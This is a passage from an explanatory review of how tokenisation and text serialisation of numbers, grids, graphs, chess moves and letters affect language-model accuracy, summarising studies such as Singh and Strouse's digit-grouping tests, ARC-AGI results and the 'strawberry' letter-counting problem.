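Singh and Strouse also tested whether the extra tokens had helped by giving the model more computation. They put separators where the left-to-right groups already ended, as in 830,208,0, which adds just as many tokens. This did not help and often lowered accuracy, partly because GPT-3.5 sometimes added zeros to the end of the number, as if to correct it. Putting extra spaces around the plus and equals signs lengthened the prompt from 195 tokens to 240, close to the 247 of the version with commas, but without a matching rise in accuracy. The grouping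 itself was therefore the likely cause.

They also looked for the effect that Razeghi and colleagues had found in GPT-J, which did better with common numbers. Without access to the training data, they used the order in which BPE had created the tokens as a rough guide to how common each one was. In 56% of its errors with left-to-right groups, GPT-3.5 wrote a more common token than the correct one, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so frequency seems to have played only a small part.

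### The fourth digit

To find the source of the errors, Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 a larger set of 1,300 problems, in which they also controlled the length of the answer. With digits grouped left to right, the model solved 844 of the 900 problems whose answer was the same length as at least one of the two numbers, but only 33 of the 400 (8.25%) whose answer was longer than both.

In all but two of the errors in this second group, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong, sometimes along with one or more of the next three. The other two replies gave either no valid answer or one of the wrong length. Having more carries makes addition harder for people, but it had no clear effect on accuracy here.

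The sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 shows why the fourth digit is prone to error. The table shows the addition one pair of tokens at a time.

| Grouping | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Tokens of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the right | 8 + 3 = 11 | 302 + 529 = 831 | 080 + 456 = 536 | 11, 831, 536 |
| From the left | 830 + 352 + 1 carried = 1183 | 208 + 945 = 1153, so 153 and carry 1 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 118, 315, 36 |

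With groups counted from the right, each pair of tokens produces one token of the answer. When groups are counted from the left, the first pair produces four digits, 1183, but the first token of the answer holds only 118. To write the next token, 315, the model has to combine the leftover 3 with the first two digits of 153, which comes from the second pair. That 3, the fourth digit of the answer, also depends on the carry from the second pair.

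This is only an illustration, since Singh and Strouse leave open how GPT-3.5 adds. Shifted groups also cannot be the whole explanation. In a sum of a seven-digit and an eight-digit number, the left-to-right groups of the two numbers are misaligned. Two-thirds of the 900 problems in the easier set had numbers of different lengths, and GPT-3.5 must have solved at least 90% of those. It failed when the answer's groups were misaligned with those of both numbers.

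The probabilities that GPT-3.5 gave to possible tokens suggest that it was guessing the fourth digit. Singh and Strouse used entropy to measure how widely it spread its probability. Entropy is zero for complete certainty and 2.3 for an even guess among ten tokens. On these problems it was at least about 2.06, whether the answer was right or wrong. The model got 8.25% of them right, close to the 10% expected from an even guess among ten. On the problems it normally solved, the entropy was about 0.03.

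Across both groupings, 81 errors remained. In 75 of them, the last digit of a token was off by one, as happens when a model misses a carry from the next token or adds a carry that isn't there.

GPT-3.5 could also regroup the digits itself. When the solved examples showed it how to copy the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the question already had commas. Using commas only in the answer helped much less, so the model evidently had to write out the regrouped problem to benefit from it.

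Later versions of GPT-3.5 depended on the grouping just as strongly. The effect was weaker in the first GPT-4, released in March 2023, and much weaker in the June version, but it grew again in GPT-4 Turbo that November. Singh and Strouse suggest that larger models are better at overcoming an awkward grouping. They assume that GPT-4 Turbo is smaller than GPT-4, though OpenAI has not published the size of either.

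### Regrouping newer models

Buckley repeated the comma test in mid-2024 with newer models and 300 additions of random numbers between 1 million and 1 billion.

| Model | Number tokens | Without commas | With commas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | Plain BPE | 28.3% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Three digits, from the left | 50.3% | 97% |
| Llama 3 70B | Three digits, from the left | 68% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | Three digits, from the left | 90.6% | 100% |
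| GPT-4o | Three digits, from the left | 94% | 98.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Three digits, from the right | 99% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Three digits, from the right | 100% | Not tested |

Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, did better than GPT-4o on plain numbers. Anthropic changed much else between Claude 2.1 and Claude 3, so the improvement between them does not by itself show the effect of the new tokens. Stronger evidence comes from Claude 2.1, which solved every problem once the numbers had commas. It could already add numbers of this size, and the irregular tokens had caused its errors on plain numbers.

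Adding commas to numbers of 18 to 20 digits raised Claude 2.1's accuracy from 0.3% to 72.7% and GPT-4o's from 89.7% to 96.3%. Even with commas, Claude 2.1 was much less accurate on long sums than on short ones, so digit grouping was not the only cause of its errors.

Researchers who run an open model themselves can change the tokens without adding any characters. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 with 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers. A ten-digit number takes four tokens whether its digits are grouped from the left (849|207|991|3) or from the right (8|492|079|913), so switching to right grouping added no tokens to the question. Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2%, although the model had never trained on numbers grouped from the right.

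In a similar test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, *From Digits to Decisions*, by the AI model hosting company Hugging Face, reports a smaller gain, from 69.9% to 79.1% on addition, and no significant change for the other operations. The lengths of the numbers probably explain part of the difference. Hugging Face averaged over many lengths, including multiples of three. At these lengths, such as six digits, a number has the same tokens in both directions, and left-to-right grouping was even slightly better when the answer needed an extra token. Right-to-left grouping was better at the lengths in between, and Zheng and colleagues tested only one such length.

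Llama 3 worked better with some new sets of tokens than with others. When Hugging Face gave it numbers as single-digit tokens, the model's accuracy dropped quickly once the numbers were more than a few digits long.

Software built around an existing model sometimes works better when it counts digits from the left. *IGC* (2025) describes a calculator module inside Llama 3.1 that worked far better when it lined numbers up from the left. Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left, so the module could find a number's first digit in the same place whatever the number's length.

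Buckley expected all future models to group digits from the right. At least one does, and its report, the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), gives Singh and Strouse's result as the reason.

### Training models with different number tokens

Regrouping shows what a trained model can do with unfamiliar tokens, but not which tokens are best to train with. Singh and Strouse described the ideal experiment as training the same model on the same data several times, changing only the number tokens. They pointed out that even this would not be entirely fair, because three-digit tokens fit more text into the same number of tokens, while single-digit tokens require more computation for the same text.

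Hugging Face ran an experiment fairly close to this one. It trained models of about 1.45 billion parameters on roughly 120 billion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. It then tested them on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with five solved examples in each prompt.

| Digits | Plain BPE | Three digits, from the left | Three digits, from the right | Single digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
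| 1 | 72% | 72% | 75% | 76% |
| 2 | 37% | 43% | 46% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 7% | 11% | 26% |
| 4 | 3% | 4% | 6% | 18% |
| 5 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 14% |

Single-digit tokens clearly worked best for numbers with three or more digits, and grouping digits from the right worked slightly better than grouping them from the left. Only the two grouping directions can be compared directly, because those two models had the same vocabulary. The others used the GPT-2 and DeepSeek tokenisers, which also tokenise ordinary words differently. Hugging Face gave models with larger vocabularies fewer layers to keep total parameters equal, so those models performed fewer successive steps in each forward pass. The gaps between tokenisers were much smaller on simple word problems.

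Yang and colleagues trained each model on a single arithmetic task to avoid differences in how tokenisers treat words. Their models had 100 million, 900 million or 3 billion parameters. The three-digit groups lined up with place value, which ruled out misalignment as a cause of poor results. The 900-million-parameter models learned to add whole numbers, add decimals or multiply, using numbers of up to eight digits. Those with single-digit tokens did best on all three tasks, with a large lead on numbers longer than any in training. Results with two-digit and three-digit tokens improved as models grew, but were never clearly better than with single-digit tokens.

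A third comparison, *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), also trained small models from scratch, with 30 million examples of each task. It too found that single-digit tokens consistently beat three-digit tokens, although they used more tokens.

These experiments agree on small models that learn arithmetic from scratch, but the results for existing models are mixed. When Yang and colleagues changed Llama 3.1's tokens and trained it further, it did substantially worse than with its original tokens. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* tried to move a model to new digit groups by training it to imitate one with the old tokeniser. Neither this method nor two others gave a better combination of arithmetic and general language ability than ordinary BPE. A model that has already adapted to one set of tokens may lose more from the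 change than it gains from better tokens.

The choice of digit tokens may also matter less for large models than results from small ones suggest, since Llama 3 and Gemma 2 both did simple sums almost without error despite their different tokens. Nor do single-digit tokens make every task on digits easy. When Yang and colleagues asked Qwen 2, which gives each digit its own token, how many digits a number had, it was almost always right for the shortest numbers, but its accuracy fell below 5% for the longer ones.

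### Reading digits and writing them

Changing the tokeniser affects both the question a model reads and the answer it writes. Baeumel and colleagues separated these effects by training small models to add three-digit numbers, choosing independently whether the question and the answer used one token per digit or one token per number. They wrote the numbers backwards, units first, to keep carries from complicating the comparison.

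They expected the form of the answer to matter more because of how models learn. During training, a model receives a correction for each token it writes. If the answer is 578 and the model writes 579 as one token, the whole token counts as wrong, just as 123 would. If it writes the digits separately, the correction applies only to the wrong one.

Models that wrote their answers one digit at a time learned quickly and reliably, whichever form the question took, while models that wrote the whole number at once learned less reliably. Baeumel and colleagues then examined the models' internal states just before the answer. They could decode only the first digit in models that wrote digit by digit, but all three digits in models that wrote the whole number. They concluded that the effect of tokenisation comes from the form of the answer.

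The accuracy of the five best versions of each kind of model makes this conclusion look too strong.

| Question | Answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | Single digits | 100% |
| Single digits | Whole number | 98.9% |
| Whole numbers | Single digits | 98.6% |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 85.3% |

Single digits in either the question or the answer were enough to bring the best models close to 100%. The form of the answer may decide how easily a model learns, but the form of the question clearly affected how well the best models performed. Singh and Strouse likewise found that GPT-3.5 benefited much more from seeing the question regrouped than from regrouping only its answer, although they tested it after its training had finished.

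The experiment also cannot show whether single-digit answers help because the corrections are more precise or because writing more tokens gives the model more computation.

Researchers often overlook differences in how models split numbers into tokens when they compare them. Baeumel and colleagues examined 120 papers on numerical reasoning from 2024 and 2025 and found that only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers. Another 83 compared models that split numbers differently without saying so, and some of the reported differences in ability may therefore come from the tokens.

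### Forecasts

Number tokens also matter in tasks with no explicit sums. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used language models to forecast series of measurements, such as monthly sales. They wrote the past values as text, had the model continue the text many times, and treated the spread of the continuations as the forecast. Without any training on the task, GPT-3 and Llama 2 often matched or beat methods designed for it.

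GPT-3 split numbers into irregular tokens, so it needed them in a special format. Gruver and colleagues put spaces between the digits and commas between the values, and left out the decimal points, so that 1.23, 12.3 became "1 2 3 , 1 2 3 0". This improved GPT-3's forecasts but worsened Llama 2's. Llama 2 already gave each digit its own token, so the spaces only added tokens that carried no information.

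*Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series* (2024) later tested the same encoding on multiple-choice questions about a time series, where it was only slightly better than plain text.

GPT-4 forecast worse than GPT-3, although it was much better at most tasks. Gruver and colleagues attribute this partly to how GPT-4 tokenises numbers. GPT-3 has tokens for a digit with a space in front, so digits separated by spaces become consecutive digit tokens. GPT-4's tokeniser splits the space from the digit, which puts a space token between every two digits. Without the spaces, it merges the digits into groups of three.

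The other likely cause is the training that turned GPT-4 into a chat assistant, which can make a model's probabilities less accurate. The chat versions of Llama 2 typically forecast worse than the original versions, and both use the same tokeniser, so the tokens cannot explain that difference. The study has no similar comparison for GPT-4, so it is unknown how much its number tokens contributed to the poor result.

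### Spaces in Python

Python programs use indentation to show which lines belong together, so they contain many runs of spaces. GPT-2's tokeniser uses a separate token for almost every one of these spaces, while GPT-4's has tokens for whole runs. Eight spaces followed by the word "return" become eight tokens in GPT-2 and two in GPT-4.

People often credit GPT-4's better Python partly to these whitespace tokens, because they let more of a program fit into the input and bring related lines closer together in the sequence. But GPT-4 was also far larger than GPT-2 and trained differently, so comparing the two models' programs does not show how much the tokens contributed.

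Experiments on other models, including Dagan and colleagues' comparison of tokenisers, give little reason to expect that code is generally easier for a model when it takes up fewer tokens. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 pieces of code split into single characters, which also broke up the runs of spaces and used many more tokens than the model's own tokeniser would have. The model's accuracy at choosing the right description of each piece from four options rose from 68.6% to 82.9%, though this task tests reading code rather than writing it.

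## 2023 to 2024: grids, boards and graphs written as lines of text

The digits of a number are already in a line, so they reach the model in the right order even when the tokeniser groups them badly. Grids, chessboards and networks have no such order, so writing one as text means choosing an order, and every choice separates some parts that are adjacent or connected in the original.

### From two dimensions to one

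The usual choice for a grid is to write it row by row from the top, with a line break after each row. Suppose that every cell and every line break takes exactly one token. In a grid *W* cells wide, the cell in row *r* and column *c*, both counted from zero, then has the position

position = *r* × (*W* + 1) + *c*.

Suppose a grid *W* cells wide is written row by row, with one token for each cell and one for each line break. Within a row, the cell to the right of a given cell is the next token. The cell directly below comes *W* + 1 tokens later, after the rest of the row, the line break and the start of the next row.

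This grid, six cells wide and four high, contains a vertical line of 2s and a horizontal line of 3s:

```
0 2 0 0 0 0
0 2 0 3 3 3
0 2 0 0 0 0
0 2 0 0 0 0
```

With a slash for each line break, the text is 020000/020333/020000/020000. Counting from 0, the 3s are adjacent, at positions 10, 11 and 12. The 2s, which a person sees as a single line, are seven tokens apart, at positions 1, 8, 15 and 22. Written column by column, the same grid is 0000/2222/0000/0300/0300/0300. This brings the 2s together at positions 5 to 8 but separates the 3s, putting them at positions 16, 21 and 26.

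A token can draw on any earlier token within a single layer, so distance alone is not the obstacle. The model has difficulty picking out the right token because the cell above is exactly *W* + 1 tokens back, and *W* varies from grid to grid. The 2s are seven tokens apart here, but they would be 21 apart in a grid 20 cells wide.

Each cell here already has its own token, so no change of tokeniser would bring the 2s together. A tokeniser that split the second row into 020|333 would also hide the separate cells.

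### ARC-AGI-1 as rows of digits

Much of the research on grids used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet published in 2019. It contains 1,000 puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the red shapes move up until they touch the blue ones. The puzzles require no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. People see coloured squares, while language models usually receive each cell's colour as a digit.

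Early language models scored close to zero on these puzzles. In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) attributed part of the failure to tokenisation. A widely used version of the test had no spaces between cells, so some tokenisers merged neighbouring cells. If the rule turns 8686 into 6868, the model may receive 86|86 and 68|68, and these tokens don't show that 8 and 6 have swapped places. When cells were kept in separate tokens, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 solved 85 of 800 puzzles, and GPT-4 solved 77.

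Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, compared several ways of writing the cells. They tested GPT-4 on 50 of the easiest puzzles, which a simple search program had already solved. One version of the prompt contained only the puzzle and instructions, while the other added two similar puzzles with step-by-step solutions to encourage written reasoning.

| How the cells are written | Solved, puzzle only | Solved, with worked examples |
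|---|---|---|
| Digits with nothing between them | 5 | 9 |
| Digits separated by bars | 11 | 12 |
| Colour words separated by commas | 12 | 13 |
| Colour words separated by bars | 8 | 13 |

Without separators, one of GPT-4's three-digit tokens could hold three cells. Putting bars between the cells prevented this and more than doubled the score when the prompt contained only the puzzle, although the bars also made the text longer. When the prompt included worked examples, the bars added only three solved puzzles, too few out of 50 to mean much. GPT-4 solved at most 13 puzzles in any format, so merged cells were a minor part of its difficulty.

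Mirchandani and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on digits. They replaced each colour's digit with a token picked at random from the vocabulary, so that 8 might become "falls" and 6 "+#". This kept the layout and left one token per cell, but prevented the model from using what it had learned about digits. Text-davinci-003 still solved 44 puzzles on average over five random sets of tokens, about half its earlier score.

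Memorisation may explain part of the drop, since the puzzles were public, the training data may have included some of them, and random tokens would make memorised solutions harder to use. It cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell, from 75% to 58%, on new program-generated sequence puzzles. The model could evidently work with patterns of arbitrary symbols, but it did better with familiar ones.

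### The same puzzles turned on their side

Xu and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 lost track of objects when their cells were scattered through the text. They took three types of puzzle with clearly horizontal or vertical objects and made a copy of each puzzle rotated by 90 degrees. Rotating a puzzle doesn't change its rule, its colours or the kind of token used for each cell. The table gives GPT-4's results out of 50 for each puzzle type and direction.

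| Puzzle type | Horizontal, as a grid | Vertical, as a grid | Horizontal, as a list of objects | Vertical, as a list of objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

The drop from 46 to 1 is the clearest evidence from this period that serialisation alone can make a model fail. The tokeniser cannot explain the drop. GPT-4 also had as many forward passes for the vertical puzzles, since their answers had the same number of cells, but it may have needed more computation within each pass because it first had to find which cells lay above one another.

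GPT-4 also failed many puzzles laid out on a single row, so the second dimension was not the only problem. Xu and colleagues built a set of these puzzles, called 1D-ARC, and gave GPT-4 50 of each type. It solved 33 when a block had to move by one cell, but only 12 when the block had to move by three. It solved 30 when it had to remove stray cells and 14 when it had to recolour blocks by size. On some types it did little better than on the ordinary puzzles, although every block was now an unbroken run of text. These types require counting cells, which is not easy in a row of identical tokens.

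ARGA, the search program that had solved the 50 easy puzzles, finds the objects in a grid. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 ARGA's list of objects and their properties instead of the rows of cells. With these lists, the gap between horizontal and vertical puzzles almost disappeared. GPT-4's score rose from 13 to 23 on the 50 easy puzzles, and from 12 to 49 on the row puzzles with a move of three cells. On the easy puzzles, it gave correct reasoning for 20 of its 23 correct answers from lists, compared with only three of the 13 from grids.

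However, the lists also gave GPT-4 a hint about what mattered in each puzzle. ARGA can divide a grid into objects in several ways, and for each puzzle Xu and colleagues used the one that suited ARGA's own search for a solution. The 50 puzzles also favoured ARGA, because it had already solved them all. On the full training set of 400 puzzles, the lists raised GPT-4's score only from 81 to 97.

More information in the prompt did not always help. When Xu and colleagues added the relations between objects to the best-performing list, GPT-4's score on the 50 puzzles fell from 23 to 16. The first version of GPT-4 that could read images solved two of the 50 from pictures, though later models changed how pictures compared with text.

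### Large grids and OpenAI's o3

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 75.7% of 100 non-public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). With 172 times as much computation, it solved 87.5%, making 1,024 attempts at each puzzle at an estimated cost of $4,560 per puzzle. GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier that year. (GPT-4's results in Xu and colleagues' study look better than GPT-4o's because they come from the easier training puzzles.)

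The version of o3 in this test read only text, so the improvement did not come from switching to images. Reasoning at length could evidently overcome much of the difficulty of working with grids written as text. But the score does not measure reasoning alone, because OpenAI had included 75% of the public training puzzles in o3's training. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with less computation available. It scored 41% and 53% at the two settings that ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports in full.

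ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, interpreted o3's leap in performance as a new ability to adapt to unfamiliar problems. Within days, the researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar, writing as anokas, offered another explanation in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*. He sorted the 400 public evaluation puzzles by the total number of cells in their example grids. Earlier models did well on the smallest puzzles but struggled above about 512 cells, while o3's limit was perhaps 4,096.

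Larger puzzles might simply have harder rules, so the post made the same comparison for people, using a study that gave each puzzle to about ten online workers. Their success did not depend on grid size. o3 did better than the average worker on small puzzles and worse on the largest.

In the most direct test, anokas enlarged puzzles without changing their rules, duplicating every row and column so that each cell became a two-by-two block. OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, o1-mini, had solved 39 puzzles at the first attempt, but it solved only 8 of those when they were enlarged.

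Some of that drop could be luck, because o1-mini does not give the same answer every time. Of a group of 57 puzzles it had solved in ARC Prize's tests, it solved only these 39, or 68%, on a second try. After the enlargement it repeated 21%, which is too low for luck alone to be a likely explanation.

Enlarging a grid makes it harder both to read and to write. Reading is harder because touching cells end up further apart. In the format OpenAI used, each cell has a separator after it, so in a grid 30 cells wide a cell is 60 tokens away from the one below. Writing is harder because one wrong cell spoils the answer. If a model gets each cell right with probability *q*, independently of the others, its chance of getting all *n* cells right is

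*q*^*n*.

With *q* = 0.999, the chance of writing every cell correctly is about 80% for a 15-by-15 grid and 41% for a 30-by-30 one. The enlargement test cannot distinguish the two difficulties, but some of o3's failures were clearly errors in writing out the grid. In several cases it seemed to apply the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size.

A limit on the size of puzzle a model can handle can make progress look more sudden than it is. Suppose 20 of 100 puzzles have fewer than 512 cells, 70 have between 512 and 4,096, and 10 have more. A model that solves 90% of the puzzles it can handle would go from solving 18 to solving 81 when its limit rises from 512 to 4,096 cells, without getting any better at finding rules. The real puzzles cluster around 1,024 cells, between the two limits. By this argument, ARC-AGI-1 made earlier models look worse at reasoning than they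 were and exaggerated o3's advance.

The argument is incomplete because anokas had no access to o3 and so could not test it on enlarged puzzles. Better reasoning could also explain the higher limit, since a model that reasons at length can check its rows and columns as it goes.

Earlier work had found that the choice between rows and columns also matters. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), which tested eight language models on ARC, reports that presenting puzzles in altered forms could at least double accuracy. According to anokas, who worked on that research, models such as GPT-4 tried each puzzle both row by row and column by column, and puzzles that depended on columns became much easier in the column format. Some of the gain may have come from having more than one attempt. Anokas also expected a smaller benefit for reasoning models, which can rewrite the grid themselves.

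The post takes seriously the objection that a general reasoner should cope with any format, since all the information is in the text and a person with a pencil could redraw the grid from the digits. But people also depend on a format that suits them, and the post repeats a comparison from a conference, that giving a language model a two-dimensional puzzle is like expecting people to reason in four dimensions.

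Both points have merit, and they support different conclusions. A system that fails when grids get larger is less general than a person, whatever the reason, so a test of generality should count those failures. But they are weak evidence that the system cannot find the rule, because o1-mini had already found 31 of the rules it failed to apply to enlarged grids.

### Graphs with no natural order

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them, called edges. In a graph of friendships, for example, each person is a node and each friendship is an edge. A grid can be written out row by row, but a graph has no first node or edge, so the writer chooses the order in which to list them.

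Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023), in *Talk like a Graph*, wrote the same random graphs in nine ways and asked PaLM 62B, a Google model, simple questions about them. Two of the nine number the nodes and differ mainly in how they arrange the edges. Take a square of four nodes with edges 0–1, 0–3, 1–2 and 2–3. The "adjacency" form lists pairs:

(0, 1), (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 3).

The "incident" form lists a node's neighbours in one sentence, such as "Node 2 is connected to nodes 1, 3." The model only has to copy the neighbours of node 2 from this sentence, whereas with the list of pairs it has to search all four pairs for the number 2, which comes second in one pair and first in another.

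PaLM's accuracy with four of the nine forms, without examples or written reasoning, was as follows.

| Form | Listing a node's neighbours | Counting a node's neighbours | Saying whether two nodes share an edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacency | 19.8% | 12.4% | 45.8% |
| Incident | 53.8% | 25.0% | 39.6% |
| Friendships between people with common first names | 4.0% | 11.2% | 46.6% |
| Friendships between *Game of Thrones* characters | 7.6% | 13.6% | 49.0% |

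Grouping each node's neighbours together in the text nearly tripled accuracy at listing them, but it was the worst of the nine formats for determining whether two nodes share an edge. The edge results are hard to interpret because the correct answer to 54% of the questions was "no", so a program that always gave that answer would have beaten PaLM with every format. *Talk like a Graph* therefore gives good evidence that how a graph is arranged in text can matter a great deal, but not that one arrangement is best.

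The friendship forms differ from the numbered ones in several ways, including word choice, length and tokens, so their low scores cannot be attributed to any one of these differences. A more controlled comparison kept the graph and its friendship description the same and changed only the question. A small version of PaLM 2 answered 42.8% of questions correctly when asked whether an edge existed, and 60.8% when asked about friendship instead. The rewording caused the gain, perhaps because the question now matched the description.

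Written reasoning nearly closed one of the gaps between forms. When the prompt included solved examples without steps, PaLM counted neighbours correctly 15.4% of the time from pairs and 33.6% of the time from the incident form. When the examples also showed the steps, accuracy rose to 71.2% and 75.0%. The model could evidently collect the scattered pairs if it could write them down. Accuracy on the other seven forms stayed below 18%, and showing the steps did not help PaLM list neighbours from the incident form, where accuracy was 30.2%, lower than with no examples.

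PaLM's best accuracy at listing the nodes *not* linked to a given node was 0.5%. Fatemi and colleagues concluded that language models lack an overall picture of a graph, since the text lists the edges that exist and leaves the missing ones to be inferred. But the task also requires more steps than finding a node's neighbours, which PaLM already did poorly. The model has to list every node and then remove the neighbours.

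Some correct answers depended little on reading the graph. PaLM usually answered that a graph contained a loop, so it was right for 91.7% of graphs in which every node links to every other, but for only 5.9% of simple chains, which never contain a loop. Changing the format can shift this habit as easily as it can improve understanding, so small differences in accuracy between the nine formats deserve little weight.

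### Chess as a list of moves

Language models usually receive a chess game as a list of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", with no description of the board. The model has to find the last move that affected a square to determine what is on it, and the relevant moves for two neighbouring squares can be far apart in the text.

Carlini reported in *Playing chess with large language models* (2023) that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could play good chess, although earlier chess programs had to be designed for the game. In November 2024, the blogger Dynomight tested a range of language models against Stockfish, a standard chess program, on low settings. Most played badly, but GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played very well, according to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024). Since the models received the same kind of prompt, move notation alone cannot make good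 play impossible.

Dynomight also found an effect due almost entirely to tokenisation. Cook (2025) recounts in *Practical consequences of tokenization details* that open-weight models played far worse when the prompt ended in a space ("1. e4 e5 2. ") than when it ended at the full stop ("1. e4 e5 2."). The models had learned to begin a move with a single token that combined the space and the "e". A space at the end of the prompt became a separate token, so the models had to continue in a way they had rarely seen.

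The game, the position and the notation were the same in both prompts, so the difference came from where the text was cut. However, this fault occurs at the end of the prompt and is weak evidence of how well tokens represent a chess position. Dynomight avoided it by letting the models write the space themselves, and the open models still lost.

A follow-up a week later examined the chat format as a possible reason. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct continues a text, while most newer models answer messages in a chat. According to Willison (2024), Dynomight brought GPT-4o almost up to the older model's level by changing the prompt to include three examples of positions with good replies and to have GPT-4o repeat the whole list of moves before choosing the next one.

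Repeating the moves gives the model no new information about the game, but it turns a chat question back into something like an ordinary game record. GPT-4's training data contained many such records, and Willison points out that OpenAI had included games by players rated 1800 or higher. Repetition also gives the model many extra forward passes before it chooses a move, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of those passes from that of the familiar format.

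*Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a post on LessWrong, gives further evidence that format matters. It describes fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on chess with the same moves arranged in different ways. Even after training on each arrangement, the model played much better when the moves formed one block of text than when they were spread over the messages of a chat.

Reasoning models later played much better chess. When o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final of a contest between language models, The Spectator's chess column called the games a huge step forward. The openings made sense, perhaps partly because millions of games are available online. The models still made serious errors later in the games, when the list of moves was longer and they were less likely to have seen the position before.

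## 2024 to 2026: letters inside tokens, spelling and counting

In 2024, counting the r's in "strawberry" became the standard example of an easy question that language models got wrong, often answering two instead of three. Long pointed out that GPT-4o receives the word as one token when it follows a space. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025), a paper on a modified kind of language model, gives the usual split as st|raw|berry. To answer from those three tokens in one step, a model has to retrieve the number of r's in each (none in "st", one in "raw" and two in "berry") and add them up.

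A correct answer therefore draws on three abilities: knowing how the tokens are spelled, using that spelling within a forward pass, and counting. Counting would be necessary even if every letter had its own token.

A model can spell a word correctly and still miscount its letters. In the *SST* paper, an ordinary model counting the Rs in "strawberry" step by step wrote out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y, wrote that there was one R, and then gave a final count of two. Tokenisation does not explain the wrong count, because the letters were no longer hidden once the model had written them out.

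### Learning to spell from ordinary text

People rarely write down which letters a word contains, because any reader can see them. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) compare spelling to common-sense facts, which everyone knows but few people state. They trained small models from scratch to see how such knowledge develops.

They invented vocabularies of 256 to 32,768 random words. Each word was one token, and all the words in a vocabulary had the same length (four, six or eight letters). They also added tokens for single letters. They then trained models on 19 tasks using sentences of 16 words. Seven tasks involved moving, removing or replacing whole words, and twelve involved letters, such as deleting every r or writing each word backwards. None of the 19 involved counting how often a letter occurs. A word that has lost a letter no longer matches any token, so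 the tokeniser splits what is left into single letters. The correct answers therefore contained scattered clues to how the tokens were spelled.

Accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose suddenly. The table gives the training step of this rise for four-letter words. The last column is for models with a small extra module that supplied the letters of each token.

| Vocabulary | Size of model | Tokens only | Tokens and their letters |
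|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10 million parameters | Not within 750,000 steps | 77,000 |
| 8,192 | 45 million | 180,000 | 53,000 |
| 8,192 | 150 million | 81,000 | 20,000 |
| 16,384 | 10 million | Not within 750,000 steps | 110,000 |
| 16,384 | 45 million | 260,000 | 53,000 |
| 16,384 | 150 million | 110,000 | 45,000 |

The module added only about a million parameters, so models without it learned late mostly because the letters were hidden inside tokens. Without the module, a model needed about 15 times as many parameters to learn as early.

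Cosma and colleagues explain the suddenness with percolation theory, which describes how scattered links join up into a connected network. Here the links run between tokens and the letters they contain, and training reveals a few at a time. Once there are enough to connect the whole network, the model begins to generalise. For words of a fixed length, the theory predicts

training steps needed ∝ √(vocabulary size),

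so doubling the vocabulary should multiply the number of steps by about 1.41. In the table, the factor is 1.44 for the 45-million-parameter model and 1.36 for the largest one.

Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring, which accepted an answer only if all of it was right. As with large ARC grids, a small gain in accuracy per symbol then greatly increases the chance of a perfect answer. For an answer of sixteen four-letter words, or 64 letters, raising the accuracy per letter from 90% to 99% increases that chance from about 0.1% to 53%. Cosma and colleagues point to earlier work in which less strict measures also turned upwards at the same moment.

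When they used Wikipedia sentences and the tokenisers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, the ordinary small model never learned the letter tasks. Much larger models do learn a good deal of spelling from ordinary text. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, looked for this knowledge in 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a property such as a word's last letter from the model's internal values, much as Wallace and colleagues had done for the size of numbers. They probed each model at the word itself, in a sentence that contained no question about it, and at the end of a question about the word.

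In all 16 models, the probes at the word identified its first, last and most frequent letters more accurately than guesses based on simple clues such as the word's length. Roughly 70% of that advantage was already present in the embeddings, before any layer processed them. The letter information at the word did not increase reliably with model size, but the information at the end of the question did. For the last letter, the probe's advantage in the smallest model was 31 percentage points at the word and 26 at the end of the question. In Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, it was 34 points at the word and 43 at the end.

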